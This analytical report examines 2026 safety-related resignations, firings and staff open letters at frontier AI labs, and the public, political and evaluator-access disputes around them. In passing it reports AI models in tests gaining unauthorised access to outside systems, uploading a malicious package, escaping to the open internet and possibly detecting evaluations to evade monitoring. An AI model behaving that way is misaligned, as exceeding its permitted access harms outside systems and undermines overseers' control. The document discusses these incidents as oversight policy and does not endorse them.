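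Anthropic told WIRED that it had consistently acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI, and pointed to its research on how models reach their decisions. It has also argued that AI companies could benefit from legally enforceable ways to coordinate. So Coxon and the company want fairly similar rules but disagree about whether it is acceptable to keep building more capable models until those rules exist. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press.

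The day after Coxon's post, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. In one, a model uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems then installed. Anthropic had found the fourth incident itself while preparing material for METR. It also admitted that it had been too confident in saying that the models appeared to believe the systems were simulated. The disclosure was useful, but it also supported Coxon's argument that labs don't yet reliably control what they build. The assessment was based on a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, so it must have been under way before he resigned.

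### How politicians and executives responded

By 10 September Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. Leike's comparable post in 2024 got 6.1 million and Sharma's about a million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who read it carefully will be much smaller.

Within about 48 hours, Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of other members of Congress, mostly Democrats, asked for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator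 Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Republican leaders in the House, which had only four working days left before the November election, gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent. A senior Democrat who spoke anonymously said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill later in September, but it had not become law by November, according to Reason magazine.

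Within days, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026). President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" and signed an agreement late that month that relies on voluntary steps by the companies. In October Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" before Anthropic's share offering, according to *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026).

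On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. He said he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control". He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit papers, told the council that OpenAI had taken days to find out that its models had reached the open internet during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

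Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also testified. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked them to give a number for the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be no more acceptable than a 20% chance. She said labs shouldn't train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", which seems harsh because nobody has a reliable number and Dwyer was proposing a demanding standard. Given Kokotajlo's testimony, the more useful question is whether OpenAI meets that standard.

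### How much Coxon caused

Much of this might have happened without Coxon. The Hugging Face attack and the staff letter asking for tools to slow AI development both came in July. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some training. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules, Nolan reported. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also warned that AI was entering a frightening phase, according to Axios. OpenAI was already largely moving in this direction when executives backed a slowdown a few days after Coxon resigned.

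The public was also more hostile to the industry than it had been when Leike or Sharma resigned. Lichtenberg cites polls in which at least 71% of people opposed having a data centre built near them. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "availability cascades", in which a claim can come to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen with true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more likely to be right than Sharma, or than Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the same danger. Coxon attributed the attention to timing, after so many models had escaped their test environments.

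He probably affected when politicians spoke and what they spoke about, since several were responding directly to his post and the council wanted to hear from him. Whether he changed any policy is much less clear. Sanders had called for AI regulation before September and might well have introduced a similar bill anyway. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation, but it was published only four days after he resigned, too early to know how long the agreement would last.

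The link to later events is weaker still. On 30 November Amodei published an essay calling for significant federal regulation, according to *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026). By then nearly twelve weeks had passed, and Anthropic had been asking for regulation before Coxon left.

### Robinson's comparison with nuclear power

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", with engineers releasing something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he argued that this approach makes failures inevitable and that each failure could do more harm as AI becomes more capable. His main example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.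 He described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working but thought a company sprinting "from one launch to the next" wasn't taking enough care.

Careful people may not be enough to prevent serious failures, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company makes 20 launches a year, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one serious failure that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A second safeguard that catches nine out of ten of these failures would reduce that chance to about 4%. Twenty launches a year is realistic, since Tech Brew counted more than 20 model updates from OpenAI in the year to February 2026.

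Robinson wanted labs to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Layers help much less if the same event can defeat several of them. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded several backup generators at once. A model that can detect when people are testing it might similarly get past both the tests before release and the monitoring afterwards. Engineers also understand reactors far better than anyone understands a frontier model, so AI labs may not be able to copy nuclear methods closely. They could still copy some, such as independent inspections and a rule that work stops after an unexpected result until someone has explained it.

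OpenAI has long argued for releasing models gradually, partly because some problems appear only when many people use a product, and it is better to find them while models are still fairly weak. That is a good argument for trial and error when the errors are small, but it is much less convincing if a single failure could be irreversible. Slower launches also wouldn't have prevented the incident Robinson cited. The models escaped during internal testing, so preventing it would have required better containment in the laboratory.

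OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These are roughly the kind of layers Robinson wanted, though the reply doesn't show how well they work. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model because it had failed the company's own safety tests. That decision counts in OpenAI's favour, but it doesn't show how many dangerous flaws the tests miss.

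### Strategy, culture and broken promises

Adler and Coxon mainly disagreed with the strategy of racing to build superintelligence. Even complete access to a lab's records wouldn't settle whether the lab should race, because the answer depends on what rivals would do and how much risk is acceptable.

Leike, Sharma and Robinson criticised how their companies worked. Records of overruled objections, staff surveys and incident reports could support or undermine such criticism, but the companies hold most of that evidence. Leike's comment about computing power and Turner's about DeepMind's founding promise were allegations of broken commitments. Outsiders can check such allegations against what the company promised if they can also find out what it did.

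Coxon said in his interviews that he had not caught Anthropic breaking its safety rules, though a reader who saw only the sentence "Neither company is acting responsibly" might think he had.

Axios called Coxon a whistleblower. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, reported that Menin used the word for Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner. The word is reasonable in ordinary speech, since all three warned of a danger, but it is mostly wrong in the legal sense because Coxon's post went to the public and described a strategy that was probably legal.

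Testifying to the council was closer to whistleblowing in the legal sense. Kokotajlo and Turner testified under subpoena, which can protect a willing witness because confidentiality agreements usually exempt information that the law compels someone to give. Coxon appeared voluntarily and so had less of this protection. One proposal before the council would give whistleblowers part of any fine an AI company pays for breaking the law, but it would not help someone in Coxon's position.

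### Quiet departures and mixed motives

Public resignations are a small and unusual sample of departures. Sutskever and Leike had run the same team at OpenAI and left in the same week. Sutskever wrote that he was "confident" the company would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, though he had reportedly been a driving force behind the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023. The two men's farewell posts on their own suggest that they saw OpenAI quite differently, which may or may not be true.

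Many others left with much less attention. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he estimated nearly half of the OpenAI safety staff who had focused on the long-term risks of AGI had left by August 2024. The departures included the co-founder John Schulman and at least seven other researchers. Kokotajlo was already a critic of the company, and his estimate doesn't show whether people left because they shared his fears or for other reasons, such as a better job.

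Researchers who explain their resignations often have several motives. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, and the company disbanded his AGI readiness team. He thought neither OpenAI nor the world was ready, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, but he was also frustrated with limits on what he could publish. Leike left for a competitor. Coxon said he might go into independent commentary or work for an organisation that audits AI companies, and a famous resignation would help with either. These other motives make it hard to tell how much of each decision to leave was about safety, though they don't make the warnings insincere.

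Some departures had no stated connection with safety. Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left in the same week of February 2026 as Sharma and Hitzig. Half of the company's founders had then gone. Both posted friendly farewells, and Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. Tech Brew nevertheless grouped the four together and described ethical concerns as what the departures had in common. In June, by contrast, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) treated a series of departures from Google DeepMind as a threat to its position in the AI race.

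## Dismissals and disputes over confidential information

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety staff around the start of October 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The three say they were doing their jobs, and that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

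All three had worked on AI safety for years. Korbak had moved to OpenAI from Anthropic and studied monitorability, which here means how well people can catch a misbehaving model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Balesni, a founding member of the testing organisation Apollo Research, worked on the same subject. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute and then co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and Balesni had also worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, for which OpenAI brought in the outside evaluator METR.

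The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the newspaper's sources said that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI was less specific, saying that the "individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

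Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter posted on 8 October and addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a supposedly less monitorable design behind OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that they had no reason to leak, because the article had hurt their own efforts to get companies to agree limits on such designs. They also denied telling the press about their dismissals. They said they had heard rumours accusing them over a board-level memo, but that OpenAI had never raised this with them.

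The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors and to avoid making its models harder to monitor. It also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI replied on X on 9 October. It said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

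OpenAI told reporters that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also said it agreed with their recommendations. It gave NPR an internal memo from the day before the letter went public, in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

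Very little new information has come out since. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still relied on the 9 October statement for the company's side. Neither side appears to have announced a lawsuit, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have commissioned an independent review of the dismissals.

### What each of the three says happened

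OpenAI has publicly described the three as a group. By their own accounts, it gave them different reasons.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | The employee's answer | What OpenAI hasn't disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | Which communication broke which rule |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property | What it thinks he shared, and with whom |
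| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She did it by accident and reported it within minutes | Whether it disputes this or found anything else |

Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. He says the company's head of safety told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. By his account, nobody gave him details or put anything in writing. His defence depends partly on dates because, according to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies while he was dealing with METR. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both could be right if the company had a clear general rule about confidential information but no settled rule about what METR could see. A dated copy of the policy and Korbak's messages to METR would probably resolve much of this. METR declined to comment.

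Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated the work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them. But a manager who knows about a project may not have approved every document that leaves the company, even if the employee reasonably believes they did. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone approved the documents Balesni shared.

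Wang's account should be the easiest to check. She had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department failed to do so. Her email program mixed the two inboxes, so she couldn't tell whose message she was opening. If this is right, OpenAI should have her request, a log of what she opened and her report to the executive, though the public has seen none of these records. The log would show whether she opened one email by mistake, which would make dismissal look harsh, or dozens, which would be hard to explain as an accident.

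OpenAI's remark that the problem went beyond an outside evaluator gives little information about what else the company found. The remark would be true if the only other violation were Wang's email, since an executive's inbox has nothing to do with METR, or if the company had found something much worse. Forlini reports that OpenAI alleged a "pattern of misconduct" but didn't link the dismissals to METR or the incident investigation. Korbak and Balesni say their conversations with outside organisations were exactly what OpenAI raised with them.

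An employer can have good reasons to withhold the details, such as protecting former staff's privacy, avoiding statements that a lawyer could use in court, or not disclosing the sensitive information again. But an employer with a weak case would also keep quiet. The three haven't faced much questioning either, since none of them responded to NPR's interview requests.

### What outside evaluators need to see

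An evaluator who sees only what a lab publishes can't do much more than any careful reader. To judge whether a lab can catch a misbehaving model, METR might need transcripts of the model misbehaving, a description of the monitoring system and a list of the cases the system missed. METR also needs to talk to people who know which records exist. An engineer might mention that the logs for one week are missing, something the evaluator would not have known to ask about.

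The same material could expose customers' data or an unfixed weakness, or save a competitor months of work. Evaluators are much smaller than the labs, and some work with several rival companies, so a lab may reasonably worry about how well they guard its files. Sometimes a safety problem can't be fully explained without revealing confidential information, as when a new design makes a model harder to monitor.

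Agreements between labs are even harder. Suppose two companies want to promise not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Each will want to know whether the other's next model already breaks the promise, but the other will probably be very reluctant to reveal that. Balesni's cross-company work dealt with this kind of problem, and the letter argues that it could succeed only through extensive communication with outsiders.

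On 12 September, Sam Altman had committed OpenAI to giving evaluators more access, on an ongoing basis and much like that of employees. The three employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify limiting or ending METR's work, but the company says it is still committed to outside evaluation. Even with more access, evaluators will learn much less if staff are afraid to talk to them. Whistleblower laws rarely protect such conversations, because METR isn't a government authority.

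### What a clear rule would say

A rule for working with evaluators would have to settle several practical matters before anyone shares anything:

- It would name the people who may receive information and say whether they can pass it on. Naming "METR" isn't precise enough, since METR investigated the Hugging Face incident together with Redwood Research.
- It would sort information by type. Staff might be free to share test results with a named evaluator, need approval to discuss the design of an unreleased model, and never be allowed to hand over the model itself.
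- It would say who can approve the cases in between, how quickly they must answer, and whether a manager's silence counts as permission. Approval would be in writing.
- It would give anyone facing an accusation the details in writing and a chance to answer them before someone who hadn't made the accusation.

Under a rule like this, Balesni and Korbak could point to a written approval, or OpenAI could point to its absence. It would do little for Wang, whose case needs a more ordinary rule about accidental access. That rule might require staff to report such access at once, and provide for correction rather than dismissal when the mistake was honest.

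Requiring approval lets the company control what its own evaluator finds out. A manager could keep an embarrassing log hidden by never answering the request, and a two-week wait for the legal department could ruin an urgent investigation. A lab could reduce these problems by approving whole categories of information in advance, letting the evaluator publish how many requests the company refused, and allowing appeals to the board's safety committee.

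OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations, which is slightly awkward for the company because one of them was to set out clearly how staff may work with outsiders. If the existing rules were clear enough to justify dismissing people, it isn't obvious why staff would need clearer ones. OpenAI could answer that its rules on confidential information were clear and that it is happy to add detail about evaluators.

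### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. They were Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on safety. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it wasn't clear what information the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was reportedly an ally of Ilya Sutskever, so the fight over Altman's removal was another possible explanation.

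In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He said that he sent the memo to board members after a serious security incident, and that the company gave him a formal warning for doing so.

The alleged leak involved another document, a set of ideas about preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said he had checked it for sensitive material and that colleagues often shared documents this way. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it was dismissing him, rather than just warning him again, because of the security memo.

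OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner raised "did not lead to his separation", and it disputed his description of its security.

If Aschenbrenner is right, OpenAI may have punished him mainly for something else, even if he did break a real rule. Companies can enforce a rule against people who annoy them and ignore it for everyone else. The document alone wouldn't show whether this happened, so an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar drafts with outsiders. The same comparison would help with the 2026 cases. If nine other people had talked to METR as freely as Korbak did and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated him differently.

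### Gebru's exit from Google

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020 began as a dispute over publication. She co-led the company's Ethical AI team and had written a paper with colleagues inside and outside Google about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said she and her colleagues had submitted it a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored relevant research. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice.

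Gebru set out conditions for staying, such as learning who had reviewed the paper, and wrote that otherwise she would agree on a date to leave. Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It also objected to an email she had sent to an internal group for women, which it called inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says Google fired her, while Dean said she resigned. She had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google ended her employment before she had agreed to a date.

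Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with her. Mitchell had reportedly used a program to search her work messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Google said that she had moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. An employee who wants to prove mistreatment often needs internal records and may break a legitimate rule by collecting them. The employer then has a reason for dismissal that would be valid even if the complaint was justified.

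Gebru's case differs from the later ones at OpenAI because the paper soon became public, so anyone could judge whether it deserved Google's objections. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised that her exit had led some staff to doubt their place at the company, but he didn't say that Google had fired her. After an internal review, Google changed its procedures for sensitive departures but didn't publish the findings.

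### Other disputes in 2025 and 2026

Benjamin De Kraker, a developer at xAI, said in February 2025 that the company had told him to delete a post or lose his job. The post ranked AI models by how well he thought they wrote code, and it placed Grok 3, which xAI hadn't released yet, below some of OpenAI's models. By his account, xAI considered the mention of Grok 3 confidential, although Elon Musk had already talked about the model in public. De Kraker resigned and left the post up. The dispute wasn't about safety, but it shows how broadly a company can define confidential information.

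A year later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior executive responsible for product policy, after she opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company also denied that her departure was related to concerns she had raised. Nobody has alleged a leak in this case. As with the October dismissals, a safety-minded employee had objected to something, the company gave another reason for removing her, and the public cannot check that reason.

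Companies also dismiss leakers when safety isn't involved. Meta said in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 people for sharing confidential information outside the company. A dismissal for mishandling information is therefore not suspicious in itself, even if the employee works on safety. Well-known cases are also unrepresentative, because people dismissed for leaking product plans have little reason to publicize it.

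### Evidence of a chilling effect

The three dismissed researchers say that OpenAI's handling of their case has made former colleagues afraid to speak. NPR quotes Wang as saying that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

This could happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell how to avoid it, so the cautious ones will stay well away from anything similar. OpenAI could reduce the fear without discussing individuals by telling staff which rules it had enforced and giving examples of conduct that is still allowed. The dismissed researchers may also have added to the fear, since a public warning that anyone could be next is frightening whether or not it is true.

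Establishing a chilling effect would require evidence that staff changed their behaviour and that fear was the reason. Signs of a change would include fewer safety concerns raised under people's own names, more raised anonymously, fewer papers written with outside groups, and contacts who no longer answer evaluators without a lawyer. A comparison with another lab would help to rule out other causes. In an invented example, 50 OpenAI employees spoke to outside evaluators in September and 30 did in November, while the number at Anthropic fell from 50 to 45. If OpenAI's number would otherwise have fallen by as much as Anthropic's, something particular to OpenAI accounts for 15 of the 20 who stopped. The cause might be fear, but it might also be a new approval rule or the end of a big investigation. Anonymous interviews or a survey could help to separate these.

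Nobody has published figures of this kind. The public evidence is mostly statements by people who have fallen out with the company. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that there was already a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what staff could publish. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune. Kokotajlo had worked there recently enough to know, but he was describing publication two years before the October dismissals, so his account isn't evidence of their effect.

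Some evidence points the other way. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, but they did so before the dismissals, and signing carried little risk. David Robinson published his criticism of OpenAI days after the dismissals, but he had already resigned. Nearly 2,700 Google employees protested over Gebru's departure, so a disputed dismissal can also lead staff to speak out more, at least when there are enough of them to feel safe.

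The three researchers' claim is plausible, and they presumably still have friends at OpenAI who tell them about the mood there. Those friends may be more worried than most, since some of them did the same kind of work. METR's staff may be better placed to notice a change, because they can compare how freely OpenAI's researchers talk to them now with how freely they did in August.

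## What open letters and surveys show about staff opinion

The dismissals left outsiders unsure what OpenAI's remaining safety staff think. Letters and surveys ought to help, because they collect hundreds of opinions at once. The largest letter so far, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised it, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode the year before.

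### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

The letter's only request is that the US government back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors. It argues that this development could accelerate until no one can understand or control the results, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

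The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi strongly supported the request and thought its mild wording was deliberate. People could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down, and he expected the word "stop" would have driven many of them away. Nate Soares, who wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, called the letter progress but said it was "softpedaling". He would have asked for an option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Both may be right, in which case the number of signatures depends heavily on how little the letter asked people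 to accept.

Seventy signatories left public comments on the first day, and they disagreed widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's effort to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". At OpenAI, David Clyde feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon, while Dylan Moore wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Danny Sawyer of Google thought careless pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he would rather governments planned it than improvised it in a crisis.

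### Who signed it

The letter was open to employees of "frontier AI companies", which the organisers interpreted broadly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list from launch day, when it had 1,134 names. Of these signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The rest worked at companies such as Thinking Machines, Inherent, Microsoft and Amazon. Most signatories listed with a job title were engineers or researchers, but recruiters and sales staff signed too. thezvi noted that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was conspicuously missing.

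Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously. An outsider can check most of the other 867 against their public profiles but has to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones. The organisers knew who some of the pseudonymous signatories were. An OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers thought it would be cooler to list him as roon.

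The list of signatories had grown to 1,293 names by 30 July and 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Jacob Coxon was on it six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders were also on the list. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed as well, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

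Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Although it was a staff letter, it was addressed to the government, not to the employers. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that "It is their company. They could just stop", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. That objection is fair to Amodei but makes less sense when applied to one of his recruiters.

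### What share of OpenAI's staff signed

Korbak and colleagues report 394 OpenAI signatories in their letter of 8 October. To calculate what share of the workforce signed, we need a headcount for the same date, but the public figures differ widely.

In March Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. If it hired at a steady rate, it would have had roughly 7,000 by 8 October. In mid-July, Palazzolo's *OpenAI* repeated the March figure, which was probably out of date. LinkedIn showed 10,473 people at OpenAI on 28 July, but that is probably too high because it counts people by their own profiles and may include contractors and former employees.

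| Headcount | Employees | 394 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| March report | 4,500 | 8.8% |
| Steady hiring to 8 October | 7,000 | 5.6% |
| Target for the end of 2026 | 8,000 | 4.9% |
| LinkedIn, 28 July | 10,473 | 3.8% |

The best estimate is therefore about 6%, though it could be anywhere from 4% to 9%. The 394 may also include people who no longer work there. Jasmine Wang, one of the three who reported the figure, had signed as an OpenAI employee before the company dismissed her.

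The letter shows that 6% of OpenAI's staff were willing to sign it, but not what the other 94% thought. People who didn't sign may have disagreed with it, disliked the wording, never seen it, been afraid, or thought petitions a waste of time. The letter gave them no way to record disagreement, and nobody put the same question to a representative sample of staff, as a pollster would.

The 394 signatures show that several hundred people at OpenAI were willing to back preparations for a slowdown, but not that at least 6% of staff want something stricter, such as a pause. If only 100 of the signers want a pause now and nobody else at OpenAI does, support for a pause is 1.4% of 7,000 employees. But the same signatures are consistent with support of about 33%, if a third of the other employees also want a pause but didn't sign, perhaps because they found the letter too weak.

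Comparisons between companies are also hard to interpret. Andrew Trask used LinkedIn headcounts on launch day to calculate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's staff may well be more worried, but they had also just seen their chief executive sign. The Google figure depends on which employees are counted. Trask divided 199 signatures by about 10,000 people, but at least one signatory worked for Google Cloud. Out of Google's whole workforce of about 187,000, the share would be 0.1%.

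### We Will Not Be Divided

In an earlier letter in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees asked more of their own employers. The Pentagon had pressed AI companies to loosen their limits on military use, and Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, while OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

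The dispute put Google and OpenAI staff in an odd position, because their companies could gain business from a rival's refusal. Their letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, opposed the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Current and former employees could sign, and Lee (2026) reported that the organisers required verification but let people stay anonymous. The letter had 176 signatures from Google and 47 from OpenAI at the time of that report, and the total later reached nearly a thousand.

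Neither company appears to have answered the letter directly. OpenAI accepted terms with the Pentagon, and Google signed its Gemini contract that spring despite further staff objections. The letter may have made negotiators more careful about wording, but nobody has shown that it did.

More people from Google and OpenAI signed this letter than signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which had about 550 signatures from the two companies on its first day and didn't gain enough afterwards to catch up. That is a little surprising, since executives supported *Pacing the Frontier* but not this letter. It suggests that a letter can attract a lot of signatures without management's approval. It doesn't prove that staff care more about weapons than about losing control of AI, because former employees could sign this letter and military contracts have been a familiar cause at Google since Project Maven.

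### Bosses, colleagues and public names

Executive support makes signing safer. A junior engineer is unlikely to get into trouble for agreeing with the chief scientist, and might hope that someone senior will notice. By contrast, the 2024 letter on the right to warn, which asked the labs to give up some of their power over staff, had only thirteen signatories. But executive support can also discourage people from signing. Some critics see every safety letter from a big lab as an attempt to keep out smaller competitors, and employees who share that suspicion may not want to sign.

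The public endorsements by Anthropic and OpenAI can't explain most of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, because about six in seven of the names listed by 2 August were there at launch, before the companies announced their support. However, staff may have known earlier that their bosses were signing. It would help to know when each person signed and who had asked them to.

Pressure to sign an open letter can come more from colleagues than from bosses. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return after the board removed him. Many presumably meant it, and some were probably worried about the company's survival and the value of their shares. But once nine in ten colleagues have signed, the rest are conspicuous, and it becomes hard to tell who signed out of conviction and who signed out of caution. That pressure couldn't have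 existed across OpenAI in July 2026, when more than 90% of staff hadn't signed, but it may have existed on any small safety team where nearly everyone had.

This kind of pressure isn't always bad. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote beside his signature that people in the US and China, and at the various labs, could coordinate once they saw that everyone else also wanted to slow down. *We Will Not Be Divided* had relied on the same idea. A public list can both reveal existing agreement and create more by making the opinion look normal, so the final count doesn't show how many signers already agreed.

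Publishing signatories' names makes an open letter more persuasive but may deter frightened people from signing. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, November 2026) summarised a Washington Post report about a sweeping non-disparagement agreement at Google DeepMind in London. Many staff had signed it as a condition of employment. Dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. It isn't clear whether Google would enforce the clause or legally could, but one anonymous employee thought that hardly mattered, because "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

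A clause like this could discourage staff from putting their names to a letter, particularly one that criticised Google. Even so, Neel Nanda and several other well-known Google safety researchers signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name. Another Google employee, Swante Scholz, wrote next to his signature, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". It isn't public whether Scholz had signed the London agreement.

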